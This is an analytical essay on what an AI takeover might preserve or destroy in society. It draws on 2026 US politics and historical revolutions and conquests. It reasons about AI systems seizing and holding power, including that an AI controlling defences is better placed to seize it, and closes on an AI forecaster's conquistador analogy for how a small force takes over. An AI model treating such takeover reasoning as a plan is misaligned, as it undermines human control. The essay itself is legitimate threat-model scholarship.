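By late 2026, American opinion had turned strongly against the speed of AI development. In a September poll cited in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll at the November congressional elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. But as the crowd in the square shows, people's opinions are a poor guide to whether they will revolt.

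The elections did not divide people into Jedlička's two blocs, those who lived off AI and those it had harmed. Leading the Future's main opponent, Public First, spent more than $63 million supporting candidates who favoured stricter regulation, and part of its money came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both groups promoted AI and relied largely on money from the technology industry, so the best-funded conflict over AI was within the industry. The votes against data centres come closer to what Jedlička describes, and his blocs might still form if many more people lose their jobs.

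Governments had done less than voters seemed to want. The main AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, and in December they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Members of Congress proposed much stronger measures. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of three new bills according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would let officials block dangerous models and limit how fast companies make their models more capable. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three bills had become law by early December. They would probably need 60 votes in a Senate where Democrats would hold 56 seats, and the president disliked restrictions on the industry.

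These events fall short of a social singularity, though Jedlička doesn't specify how much redirection would count as one. People mostly pursued their aims through unions, elections and legislation, so existing institutions were handling the conflict and new ones had not replaced them. At the end of 2026, today's social order was still the right baseline for judging what a takeover would change in the United States. This conclusion may not apply to Europe or China, where Jedlička expects a different course.

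The clearest change in AI development itself came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. Public pressure may have contributed, but Amodei had his own reasons to worry about AI that improves itself. The next day, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos presented a large new model that anyone could download and modify.

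## How privilege and institutions have outlived revolutions

An upheaval can destroy a legal order and still leave people with many of the advantages they held under it. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, but the South kept its large plantations, worked by poorly paid Black labourers, until the middle of the twentieth century. The Chinese Communists confiscated the landlords' land around 1950, but by 2010 the landlords' grandchildren were earning more than their neighbours. Much of the South's economic system survived, whereas Chinese families recovered even though their economic system had changed radically. These two kinds of persistence have different causes, so an AI takeover might end one without ending the other.

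### How an elite can cancel a reform

Colombia had eight constitutions in the nineteenth century and Bolivia had eleven, yet working conditions on the land in much of Latin America changed little after colonial rule. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006) uses a mathematical model to explain how economic rules can change so little when political rules change so often. A reform can take away an elite's legal (de jure) power, but the elite can respond by spending more to gain power in practice (de facto). The model qualifies Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier account, in which winning the vote gave the poor a lasting say over taxes.

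The model has a small group of landowners and a very large number of workers. The landowners want to hold wages below the level that a free labour market would set, and the workers want the free market. Every period follows the same steps:

1. Each landowner decides how much to spend on the group's de facto power, for example on lobbying, bribes or armed gangs.
2. The workers turn out to be well or badly organised, which nobody could predict.
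3. The stronger side decides whether the labour market will be free, and whether the country will be a democracy in the next period.
4. The workers farm the land, the landowners pay them, and a new period begins.

Two equations describe the contest for power. The elite's power is

P_E = φ · Z

where Z is the landowners' total spending and φ is the power that each unit of spending buys. The citizens' power is

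P_C = ω + η · I

where ω is the strength of their organisation, which varies at random, and η is the advantage that democracy gives them through votes and legal parties. I equals 1 in a democracy and 0 otherwise. The elite wins whenever P_E is at least as large as P_C.

The workers spend nothing in this model, because each is one of very many and would leave the cost to the others. The landowners are few enough for each one's contribution to make a difference. Mosca made this point about organised minorities, and Acemoglu and Robinson quote him at the start of their paper.

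If the country becomes a democracy, the workers gain η units of power. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that the landowners' total spending then rises by η/φ, which adds exactly η to their power and cancels the workers' gain. For example, suppose φ is 2, η is 6, and the landowners spend 10 under a dictatorship. They have 20 units of power, so the workers win only if ω is above 20. In a democracy, the landowners spend 13 and have 26 units. The workers have ω plus 6, so they still win only if ω is above 20.

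The landowners' chance of winning is the same under either regime because each landowner keeps spending until spending more would bring in less than it costs. Victory is worth the same under both regimes, since it brings cheap labour now and a dictatorship in the next period, and power has the same price. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance, meaning that political institutions change but repressed wages are exactly as likely as before. Landowners do have to spend more under democracy to get the same chance.

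The exact cancellation depends on convenient assumptions, especially that power rises in strict proportion to spending. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore also looked at cases in which landowners can make up only part of their loss. Democracy may make bribery and violence less effective, or it may bring reforms that take time to undo. In either case, a democracy is more likely than a dictatorship to be democratic in the next period. They call this state dependence, where "state" means the country's current regime.

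In another version of the model, landowners need ξ more power to overthrow a democracy than to control its labour laws. Landowners whose power lies between P_C and P_C + ξ can keep wages down but can't abolish elections. This can produce what Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy, in which elections continue for a long time while the elite gets the economic policies it wants. Wages are even more likely to be repressed than under a dictatorship, because landowners who spend heavily in the hope of ending democracy also win more of the contests over wages. This result is fragile, since it depends on an assumption about how the workers' strength varies, and the workers defend such a democracy only because the model assumes they value it for its own sake.

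Colombia has had some features of a captured democracy. Its two main parties first competed in 1850, and in 1958 they agreed to divide the legislature equally and take turns at the presidency for 16 years. A new party, the Unión Patriótica, won 14 seats in the national legislature in 1986. Assassins had destroyed it within two years. Amnesty International reported that more than 500 party members had been murdered, including four members of congress and a presidential candidate.

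Other evidence for lasting elites is weaker than it looks. Acemoglu and Robinson cite genealogical research which found that 48 Central American presidents were descended from one sixteenth-century conquistador, Cristóbal de Alfaro. But a man who lived that long ago may have an enormous number of descendants, most of whom never became president.

### The American South after slavery

Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South after the Civil War. Freed slaves gained the vote, and until 1877 Republican politicians contested power in the region with the Union army's help. But the planters kept their land. President Andrew Johnson vetoed a plan to give freed slaves 40 acres. The historian Jonathan Wiener followed planter families in five Alabama counties through the census and found that they kept their elite status at about the same rate as before the war. Of the 25 largest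 landowners in 1870, 18 came from families that had belonged to the elite in 1860.

The planters used their wealth and local standing to recover much of what they had lost. They staffed or won over the Freedmen's Bureau, the agency that supervised the freed slaves. Alabama's Black Code of 1865 banned vagrancy and "enticing" labourers away from an employer, which made it hard for workers to leave for better pay. Planters used Ku Klux Klan terror to keep Black workers in the cotton fields. After the Union army left, poll taxes and literacy tests took the vote away from Black and poor white citizens. Income per head in the South fell from about 70 per cent of the American average before the war to about half, and stayed there until the 1940s.

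Acemoglu and Robinson use this history to illustrate their model, not to test it. Much the same families still held the land, and the same people worked it for very little, but class relations did change because planters could no longer own or sell their workers. "Invariance" would therefore be too strong a word.

The system broke down only after the Second World War, when several things changed within a few years. The number of Black workers leaving the South rose sharply in the 1940s. The mechanical cotton picker arrived in 1949, and by the end of the 1950s it was picking half the crop in the main cotton states. The civil rights movement, the Supreme Court and Congress then took away much of the planters' control over politics. By then planters found it harder to keep workers, but they also needed fewer of them.

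This ending complicates the argument that people lose their rights once rulers no longer need their work. Black Southerners gained rights in the same years that a machine took over one of their main jobs. The planters had repressed them to keep their labour cheap, but that labour was becoming less valuable. Black Southerners could also find work in other parts of the country, and the federal government could overrule the Southern states. If AI did nearly all the work everywhere and also controlled the federal government, neither of these would help.

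Acemoglu and Robinson expect an elite to offset political reforms only while the reforms leave the political structure, the identity of the elite and the source of its income largely unchanged. They therefore recommend changing several things together. A country could introduce democracy while also stopping the elite's violence, or while developing other industries so that workers have alternatives to farm work and landowners earn less from cheap labour. Their example of a successful combination is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which dethroned a king, strengthened Parliament and shifted economic resources.

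An AI takeover replaces the elite by definition. If machines also do the work, the old elite loses the income it drew from labour. Acemoglu and Robinson's model therefore does not support the idea that old elites always return to power, whoever defeated them. It might apply better to a partial takeover in which AI systems had de facto power but people still voted. Giving voters more legal rights might then only lead the AI systems to put more effort into persuasion or bribery. But the model was written about people, and applying it here assumes that AI systems would weigh effort against gains as landowners do.

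### The landlords' grandchildren in China

China's revolutionaries attacked the old elite much more thoroughly. Between 1947 and 1953, local committees gave each rural family a class label, mainly according to how much land it held. They took land, cattle and tools from landlords and rich peasants, about 6 per cent of the rural population, and gave them to poorer families. Children inherited their father's label, and the labels stayed in force for decades.

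Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, used these labels to trace what became of the families. They collected landholding records from 639 counties to measure the land reform. To study later generations, they used a 2010 national household survey that asked people what label their family had received. Among 26,400 adults in rural counties, they compared people from elite families with others of about the same age in the same county.

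Within about five years, the land reform cut the average Gini coefficient for land within a county from 0.5 to 0.1. In about two-thirds of the counties, landlords ended up with slightly less land per person than poor peasants.

The Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong launched in 1966, then removed the elite's lead in education. Most universities stayed closed until 1972, and admission to the few remaining courses depended mainly on class labels and political record. People from elite families had previously been about 10 percentage points more likely than others to finish secondary school, but this lead disappeared among those who reached secondary-school age during the Cultural Revolution. In 2010, people from elite families born between 1940 and 1965 earned about 18 per cent less than their peers.

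The next generation reversed this. Among people born between 1966 and 1990, those with elite grandparents earned 16 per cent more than their peers and had spent about nine months longer in school. The 16 per cent figure is from the revised study. The first draft, *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), put the earnings gap at 17 per cent.

Alesina and colleagues also estimated how likely people are to be in the top tenth of incomes if their grandparents were. The chance is 14.5 per cent in China, 14.1 per cent in the United States, 13 per cent in Russia and 10.1 per cent in Taiwan. If grandparents made no difference, it would be 10 per cent. These figures are partly calculated rather than observed, because few countries have data on three generations. After two revolutions, China seems to have about as much inherited advantage as the United States, although most grandchildren of the rich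 end up below the top tenth in both countries. The revolutions may still have had a lasting effect, since nobody knows how much advantage Chinese families would have inherited without them.

The old families recovered their incomes but not their political power. The Communist Party, which still ruled the country, largely excluded them. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020), an analysis of all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015, concludes that those founded in violent social revolution are especially durable. The regimes in Russia, China, Cuba and Vietnam each lasted more than half a century. A revolution can therefore change who rules and who owns the land for a very long time, while having much less effect on which families prosper.

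### What the families passed on

Alesina and colleagues doubt the simplest explanation, that landlords hid some of their wealth, because people from landlord families were more likely than others to go hungry in the famine of 1959–61, only about a decade after the confiscations. Private ownership of land also ended soon after the land reform, and rural families did not get their land back later. The grandchildren did not receive more money from relatives living elsewhere, either. Most of the old elite survived the violence, so the survivors were probably not just the ablest families.

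Parents seem to have passed on skills and habits at home. The generation that grew up during the revolutions had no more schooling than its peers, and perhaps less, but it read better, by about as much as two years of education usually adds. The grandchildren were more likely to say that success depends on hard work, and they worked about 235 hours more a year. When Alesina and colleagues accounted for differences in values and attitudes, the income gap shrank by three-quarters. They advise caution about this result because people who do well may come to believe that effort explains success, although adolescents who had not yet started work held similar attitudes.

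The difference in attitudes was largest among grandchildren who lived with their parents, and it almost vanished among those whose parents had died. This supports the idea that families taught these values, since people whose parents had died couldn't have chosen to live with them. But the finding doesn't show that the income gap vanished too. Family connections may also have helped descendants of the old elite, who were still more likely to marry one another.

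The results might be different for an aristocracy that lived on rents, which might have taught its children less about hard work. Chinese landlords owned about six acres per person on average, roughly six times as much as poor peasants, and many worked the land themselves, so it isn't surprising that they taught their children to work hard. Recovery also requires that enough people survive. Alesina and colleagues mention research finding that the Holocaust did lasting damage to the places in Russia where it happened.

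The timing of these families' recovery matters most for comparisons with AI rule. It began after 1978, when universities had reopened and the government again allowed private business. The longer people's careers overlapped with the new market economy, the more their family background helped them. The families' skills did little for their incomes while the state refused to reward such skills. But the families kept them, and their children profited when employers wanted them again.

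### Slaveholders' sons and communist managers

In the American South, family connections seem to have mattered more than skills. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compared white households that were equally rich before the Civil War but owned different numbers of slaves. By 1870 the larger slaveholders had lost much more of their wealth. According to Bunk's *White Americans' Hold on Wealth Is Old, Deep, and Nearly Unshakeable*, the loss was 38 per cent at the median and 75 per cent among the richest.

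By 1900 the slaveholders' sons had almost caught up with comparable men, and by 1940 the grandsons had caught up completely. In an earlier draft, Ager and colleagues found that the grandsons had overtaken their counterparts in education and occupation. Many of the sons had married into other former slaveholding families. Business talent and skills learned at home appeared less important, though the published version says only that marriage and connections "may have aided" the recovery.

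The South may have differed from China because its elite families could still help one another. Planters had lost their slaves, but they had kept land and soon regained control of local politics, so a well-placed father-in-law could provide a farm or an introduction. In China, the relatives of a landlord's son had lost their land as well. The comparison between white families doesn't measure the gap between them and the people they had enslaved, which remained very large.

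The sociologist Iván Szelényi studied Hungarian villagers who took up private farming when the communist government began to tolerate it. In *Socialist Entrepreneurs* (1988), he found that many came from families that had been building up farms before collectivisation stopped them. *Making Capitalism Without Capitalists* (1998), by Szelényi, Gil Eyal and Eleanor Townsley, found that educated managers and technical experts in Central Europe often kept or improved their positions after communism fell in 1989, while officials who had relied only on their Party rank tended to do badly.

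Like the Chinese families, the managers had skills that people in the new economy would pay for. But Party rank lost much of its value when the Party lost power, just as a landlord's title to his fields lost its value when the state stopped recognising it.

### Whether the same advantages would survive machine rule

Privilege and institutions have outlived revolutions in at least five ways, each of which has worked only under certain conditions. None of the research was about machines, so these conditions are a better guide to an AI takeover than the outcomes of those revolutions.

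| Channel | An example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Skills taught at home | Reading and work habits in Chinese landlord families | Somebody who will pay for human ability |
| Kin networks | Marriages between former slaveholding families | Relatives with jobs, credit or influence to share |
| Organisation | Southern planters' control of politics | Officials to influence, or the means to threaten them |
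| Wealth | The land that planters kept after 1865 | Rulers who protect property |
| Administrative routine | French offices that served successive regimes | Rulers who want the results, or find the routine costly to replace |

Skills taught at home would keep their value if AI rulers still needed people. If AI systems took over a country and left its hospitals and ministries to human staff, the children of doctors and officials would probably go on getting many of the best jobs. This would change if the systems could do the work better. Children who learned to read early and work hard would be as capable as the grandchildren of Chinese landlords, but they would have no entrance exams to sit or employers to impress. Families might keep some of their skills for a generation without reward, as they did in China, but they would have less reason to if they expected the change to be permanent.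 If customers still wanted human performers, as Imas expects, a family of musicians could still pass on an advantage over other families.

Kin networks have the same dependence, though less directly. An uncle can help his nephew find a job only if there are jobs and somebody listens to the uncle. Family ties might become more valuable than before if the machines governed through a few trusted people, since a relative among them could pass on information or requests. If AI systems dealt with every person directly and ignored recommendations, connections would bring company and practical help but very little privilege.

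An elite needs more than organisation to stay in power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, its power also depends on φ, which is how much influence its money buys. Planters could bribe a politician or send an armed gang to a polling station. If AI systems held the offices and commanded the police, a club of former ministers might be as united as the planters but have nobody to bribe. Its φ would be close to zero, so even heavy spending would gain it little influence. The club would have more success while the AI systems still needed human officials, or if someone found a way to tamper with the systems.

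Unlike the other family advantages, wealth doesn't require anyone to value its owner's abilities, but it does depend on whoever enforces property rights. Courts and sheriffs protected the planters' property, while the Chinese landlords faced a state that wanted their land. Machine rulers might respect property because their training inclined them to obey the law, or to secure owners' cooperation. They might also quickly cancel all shares. Inherited wealth would therefore be either the most durable family advantage or the first to go, depending on whether the new rulers chose to uphold property rights.

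Unlike all of these, administrative routine can continue without benefiting anyone in particular. Suppose that AI systems take over a land registry and dismiss the clerks, but keep the plot numbers because the tax, water and electricity systems all use them. The clerks' families lose their incomes, but the registry keeps working. Weber argued that offices survived because nobody could quickly replace their trained officials. That explanation would no longer apply, but the registry's records could still survive because changing them would mean changing everything connected to them.

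China's class labels outlasted the classes they described. People labeled "landlord" in 1950 lost their land within a few years, but village collectives and the security services kept the label in their files, and it still affected their children's schooling and careers during the Cultural Revolution. The revolutionaries had created these labels themselves, and the labels preserved a disadvantage rather than a privilege. AI systems that inherited today's credit scores, job titles and citizenship records could likewise keep sorting people by them after the banks and employers were gone.

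An AI takeover could end these routines, though, because a capable system might rewrite every connected database in a week. It would be more likely to keep a map of the water pipes than a list of people who went to good schools.

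## What happened when outsiders or armed servants took power

Planters, landlords and revolutionaries belonged to the societies they fought over. AI systems would be more like foreign conquerors, because they would not come from any of a society's families. They would also resemble soldiers who turn on the masters who trained them, because people built them to serve. Both kinds of takeover have happened many times, and the four questions about rulers, offices, property and families apply to each.

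A plausible hypothesis is that a society's structure survives conquest when the new rulers live off the work of the conquered and have no plan to change the society. Such rulers need tenants who pay rent, so they have little reason to disturb the existing arrangement. This hypothesis extends the argument about rulers' dependence on the ruled to conquest, which the historians and economists cited below did not set out to do.

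### England after 1066

In 1086 William the Conqueror's officials surveyed England and produced Domesday Book, which records who held land on the eve of the Norman Conquest and who held it twenty years later. *Domesday Book and the transformation of English landed society, 1066–86* (Baxter and Lewis, 2019) presents the first results of a project to identify every landholder named in the survey. The work is slow because the survey lists about 29,000 pieces of property but only some 1,800 different personal names. To tell apart landholders who shared a name, the researchers use clues such as how rare the name was and how far apart the estates lay, so their totals are estimates.

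The old upper class lost nearly all its land. Baxter and Lewis count about 1,600 "English" landholders in 1086, including foreigners who had settled before the conquest. Together they held about 8 per cent of the country's landed wealth, and 59 of them held more than three-fifths of that share. These 59 included bishops and abbots, but also goldsmiths, a cook, a huntsman and a falconer. The lands of Regenbald, who had been chancellor to King Edward the Confessor, brought in £32 a year before the conquest and about £100 in 1086. The new king evidently had a use for people who knew how the household and the government worked.

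William also kept the shires and the office of sheriff, and his surveyors arranged Domesday Book by shire. His main innovation was in how land was held. Domesday Book describes all land as either the king's own or held from him, directly or through another lord. Historians still disagree about whether all land was really held from the king. When a great landholder died, the king could take the income from the estate until the heir paid to inherit it. Such rights, together with income from vacant bishoprics and abbeys, supplied about a third of the wealth of William's son Henry I.

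The Norman conquerors mostly broke up the old English estates and assembled new ones. Some historians have argued that a Norman lord usually took over one English lord's hall and collected the same rents. But Baxter and Lewis found only 26 lay lords holding directly from the king who got at least half their land, by value, from a single predecessor. Even these lords usually took land from many other people too. Geoffrey de Mandeville received 55 per cent of his estate from one man, Esgar the staller, but he had 218 predecessors in all.

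The new distribution favoured the king. The annual value of royal land, excluding what his tenants held, rose from about £8,200 to about £16,300, while the combined value of estates worth more than £750 a year fell by 44 per cent. William divided nine-tenths of the kingdom's landed wealth between himself and about 150 others. Lords of middling wealth became more numerous and richer.

Between 1066 and 1086, the number of free people who held land worth £1 a year or less fell by roughly nine-tenths, from about 34,000. The surveyors had moved most of the others into the class of peasants who worked for a lord, presumably because their condition had become worse. The total value of land rose by 5 per cent, even though Yorkshire lost two-thirds of its value after William's army devastated the north. Baxter and Lewis suggest that growth, inflation and higher rents all contributed to the rise, but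 can't say how much each mattered.

Lords lived off peasants both before and after the Norman Conquest of 1066, so class relations survived in outline. But more than the rulers changed for a small farmer who had owned a few acres and now owed labour to a Norman.

### Manchu emperors and Chinese officials

The Manchus came from beyond the Great Wall, to the north-east of China. In 1644 a Chinese rebel army captured Beijing, and the Ming emperor hanged himself. A Ming general on the frontier then joined forces with the Manchus to drive the rebels out. The Manchus kept the capital for themselves, took almost four decades to subdue the whole country, and ruled as the Qing dynasty until 1912.

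The Manchus were a tiny minority of China's population, and they governed mainly through existing institutions. They kept the six ministries in Beijing, each with one Manchu and one Chinese head. They already knew how to use these ministries because they had copied them in their own state in 1631, with the help of Chinese advisers. By 1646 they had also resumed the civil service examinations on the Confucian classics. They claimed the Mandate of Heaven, the old justification for imperial rule, and said they had come to punish the rebels who had destroyed the Ming.

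They also brought their own institution, the Eight Banners, which organised Manchu soldiers and their families, along with Mongol and Chinese allies, into hereditary military units. Bannermen lived in separate quarters in the main cities and drew stipends from the state. To support them, the government seized farmland around Beijing, and many Chinese farmers there lost their fields or became the bannermen's labourers. The Ming princes also lost their estates. But in most of the country, landlords kept their land and tenants kept paying rent.

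Chinese landed families could still rise by preparing their sons for the examinations, though Manchus held far more of the high posts than their share of the population. The Manchu government ordered Chinese men to shave the front of their heads and wear a Manchu pigtail, and its armies massacred the people of several lower Yangzi cities that resisted. In 1661 it punished more than 13,000 members of the gentry in that region over unpaid taxes. The government wanted obedience and money from the landed class, but did not remove it.

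Of these conquests, the conquest of China came closest to replacing the elite without changing the structure of society. It replaced less of the elite than the conquest of England did, because the conquerors took the top positions and shared the rest with the existing upper class.

### The slave soldiers who took Egypt

In 1250, Egypt's rulers were overthrown by their own guards. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub had bought large numbers of boys, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. His officers converted them to Islam, trained them as cavalry and then freed them, and they became his most reliable troops. The Arabic word for such soldiers, *mamluk*, means "owned". They had no relatives in Egypt, so a ruler who distrusted the powerful local families could expect them to depend on him alone.

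Al-Salih died in 1249, while a French crusading army was invading Egypt. His mamluks helped to defeat it. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then began promoting his own followers at the mamluks' expense, and in May 1250 they killed him. Al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, herself a former slave, ruled for about three months before a mamluk commander, Aybak, became sultan. Mamluk sultans governed Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

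The mamluk takeover is perhaps the best human analogy for a takeover by machines built to obey. Unlike Weber's indispensable but powerless slaves, the mamluks had weapons, an organisation and, by 1250, their freedom. If the analogy holds for machines, an AI system that runs a country's defences is better placed to seize power than one that does an equal amount of administrative work.

After the mamluks took power, they kept the sultanate and its treasury. Scribes, many of them Christians, went on recording the taxes, and learned Muslim families supplied the judges. In 1258 the Mongols killed the caliph in Baghdad, who was in theory the head of the Muslim community. Three years later the mamluk sultan Baybars installed a member of the same dynasty as caliph in Cairo, which gave a government of former slaves a respectable claim to rule.

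The mamluks also did not change who worked the land. Under the previous dynasty, the sultan had assigned officers the tax revenue of particular villages, and in return the officers kept soldiers ready for him. Mamluk commanders took over these assignments, but the sultan could revoke them at will, so the commanders were not landowners in the European sense. In 1315 a sultan used a new land survey to raise his share of the revenue from 4/24 to 10/24. For peasants, these changes mostly affected where their grain went after it left the village.

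For more than 250 years, Egypt's Mamluk elite renewed itself mainly by buying boys from abroad and training them, and inheritance played a much smaller part than in most aristocracies. These recruits usually filled the highest military posts. The commanders' own sons, born free in Egypt, mostly had lesser careers, although one family kept the sultanate for about a century. Egyptian families could produce rich merchants and famous judges but hardly ever a commander.

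### Local lords and forced labour in Peru

In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, and the Spaniards killed him the next year. Over the following decades the Spaniards removed the top level of the Inca state but left many local lords in place, because they knew who lived in each village and could make people work.

The most important use for such lords was the *mita*, a forced labour system that the Spanish government ran from 1573 to 1812. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) reports that more than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men at a time to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Each man was supposed to serve once every seven years, and some had to travel 1,000 kilometres each way. Local lords selected the men, delivered them and made sure they turned up for work. A lord who couldn't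 find enough men had to pay in silver to hire labourers instead.

The Spaniards kept the Inca word mita but changed the labour system it referred to, though textbook accounts often present the mita as an Inca institution that they kept. Dell points out that the Inca system required nearly all married men in the empire to give the state several months' labour a year, mostly in farming near home. The Spaniards chose which districts to draft by their distance from the mines and by altitude, since they believed that only highlanders could survive the work. The lords' position also changed, because they now owed men to a foreign mining industry. Most of these changes could not be seen from the names of offices and duties alone.

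The government's need for miners also shaped who owned land. Large estates would have competed with the mines for workers, so the colonial government restricted Spanish landowners' estates in the mita districts and favoured land held in common by the villages. Spanish-style estates spread outside those districts.

These effects long outlasted the mines. Dell compared districts on either side of a stretch of the old mita boundary. As far as she could tell from records made just before 1573, the two sides had been alike. Today, households in the former mita districts consume about 25 per cent less, and stunted growth in children is about 6 percentage points more common. She traces part of the difference to land ownership. After independence, the government abolished communal ownership without giving peasants titles they could enforce, and outsiders seized much of their land. Large landowners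 outside the mita districts had secure property and the political connections to get roads built, which small farmers still use.

In Peru, the Spaniards kept some of the old elite and much of the village system, but reorganised work and landholding around silver. The structure of society changed far more there than in Egypt, although Peru's new rulers depended just as heavily on local labour.

### Colonists who wanted the land

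The historian Patrick Wolfe distinguished settler colonies from colonies like Spanish Peru, which exploited native people for their labour. In his account, settlers come mainly for land and intend to stay, so they have less use for native people than a mine owner does. Settler colonies are therefore organised around eliminating native societies, by killing, expulsion or forced assimilation. Wolfe wrote that "invasion is a structure not an event", meaning that the elimination continues for as long as the settler society does.

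Australia was his leading example. British colonists brought their own courts, property law and wage labour rather than taking over Aboriginal offices or collecting rent from Aboriginal landholders. Australian law did not recognise Aboriginal title to land until 1992. The answers to all four questions changed at once. Rulers, offices and owners were new, and the old leading families had no recognised place, though Aboriginal people and their institutions survived in many areas.

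The contrast between land and labour does not hold everywhere in Australia. Cattle stations in the north relied heavily on Aboriginal workers, often for little or no pay, many of whom could keep living on their ancestral land. In 1966 Gurindji stockmen and their families walked off the Wave Hill station in a dispute over wages and land, and in 1975 the government returned part of that land. These exceptions support the reasoning behind Wolfe's distinction, because colonists who needed workers had a reason to keep people nearby, and the workers could withhold their labour.

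Settler colonies are the closest human example of rulers who can do without the existing population. Machines that wanted sites for power plants and data centres, and could run them without human help, would want land as settlers did. But they might have no motive to dispossess people if there was enough land for both, or if they cared about the people living on it.

### French armies and German guilds

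In other conquests, outsiders depended on the local population and changed its institutions anyway. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu and Cantoni, 2011) describes the parts of Germany that France controlled between 1792 and 1815. Before the French arrived, guilds decided who could enter most trades in the towns. In the countryside, nobles and clergy often paid no tax, had separate courts and collected dues from peasants. In the Rhineland, peasants could not move freely.

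The French held the Rhineland by 1795, and by 1798 they had abolished its guilds and the seigneurial rights that lords held over peasants. In 1802 they introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. Napoleon brought similar reforms to the states he set up further east, such as the Kingdom of Westphalia, which he gave to his brother Jérôme.

The French plundered the Germans heavily, living partly off the local population while dismantling its old order. Acemoglu and Cantoni identify several motives for dismantling it. Many French leaders believed in the ideals of the Revolution and wanted to spread them. They also wanted friendly states between France and its enemies. The last motive is one that a conqueror without ideals could also have acted on. Taking privileges away from nobles, clergy and urban oligarchs weakened the people most able to resist, which made conquered territory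 easier to control.

Some reforms compensated lords instead of expropriating them. German laws that ended feudal dues usually let peasants buy them out, typically for 20 to 25 times the annual payment. The lord lost a privilege but received capital he could invest.

After Napoleon fell, the reforms survived in some places but not others. Prussia gained most of the Rhineland, where a new local elite that had benefited from the French codes fought successfully to keep them. The old dynasties returned to Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel and tried to undo the reforms. Brunswick restored its guilds in 1815 and did not abolish them again until 1864.

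It is harder to say how much of this the occupation caused. Acemoglu and Cantoni built an index from the number of years four reforms had been in force. By 1850 it averaged 32 in the occupied territories and 16 in unoccupied ones west of the river Elbe. But Baden, which the French never ruled, scored 34, and Prussia's eastern provinces scored 27. Their governments had modernised partly to avoid defeat by France.

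Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, dispute the claim that French reforms made German regions grow faster. They argue that the index behind it uses wrong dates, and that correcting them removes the model's explanatory power. Their objection also makes the comparison between occupied and unoccupied states unreliable. It has less bearing on the point here, that foreign rulers could set out to abolish parts of a social order from which they were drawing revenue.

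### How well the hypothesis fits

The six cases vary in both of the conditions that the hypothesis names.

| Case | Did the new rulers live off local work? | Did they have a programme for changing society? | What happened to the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt after 1250 | Yes | No | It largely survived |
| China after 1644 | Yes | No, apart from provision for their soldiers | It largely survived |
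| England after 1066 | Yes | None announced | Lords and peasants remained, but most small free holders lost that status |
| Peru after 1532 | Yes | Yes: religious conversion and silver | Villages and local lords remained, with new duties |
| Australia | Mostly no | Yes: a settler society | Colonists replaced it |
| French-ruled Germany | Partly | Yes: the Revolution's reforms | Guilds and feudal dues ended, in some states only for a time |

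Egypt and China fit the hypothesis well. Australia and Germany fit it too, because in each country the rulers failed to meet at least one of the two conditions and the structure of society changed.

The hypothesis predicts that England's social structure would survive the Norman Conquest, because William claimed to be Edward's lawful heir and promised to uphold English law, and his followers lived off English peasants. Yet the conquerors reorganized the estates and lowered the status of tens of thousands of small farmers. They seem to have done so because they lived off local work. A new lord with soldiers to pay and no ties to the village had good reason to demand more from it. The conquerors' dependence on the peasants preserved the division between those who worked and those who lived off their work, but it did little to protect the terms on which the peasants worked.

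Peru also suggests that it matters less whether conquerors need people's work than whether they want the kind of work people are already doing. Its Spanish rulers had an ideological programme, since they tried to stamp out the Inca religion, but the mita, their system of forced labour, owed more to the price of silver than to theology. The old order had produced food, cloth and roads for the Inca state, but it had not produced silver in anything like the way the Spanish wanted. They kept whatever parts of that order helped them get it.

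A ruler that depends on the people it rules can transform class relations quite thoroughly if it wants them to produce something different. Suppose AI systems took over a country and needed electricity more than anything else. They might keep the mayors and require each town to send a seventh of its adults to build power lines. The mayors would have the same titles, but teachers and shop assistants would be digging trenches 500 kilometres away.

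The French case also makes the condition about having no programme less clear-cut. If abolishing privileges makes conquered people easier to govern, rulers may adopt a programme out of self-interest. AI rulers with no opinion about property could still break up large fortunes or dissolve an officer corps because these were the most likely centres of resistance.

Six cases cannot establish a general law, particularly when anyone who proposes the hypothesis already knows how they turned out. A real test would list all the conquests in some period, have people who did not know the hypothesis classify the rulers' needs and aims, and then compare the outcomes. Without such a test, the hypothesis is a useful summary of a few well-known conquests, and it needs two corrections to fit England and Peru.

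### The conquistadors as a warning about AI

The best-known argument from historical conquests in the debate about AI is about how a takeover might succeed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was answering people who thought that an AI system could take over the world only if it was stronger than everyone else combined. He wrote about three commanders of the early sixteenth century: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Cortés and Albuquerque won even though Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many soldiers as the Aztec capital had, and Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand men.

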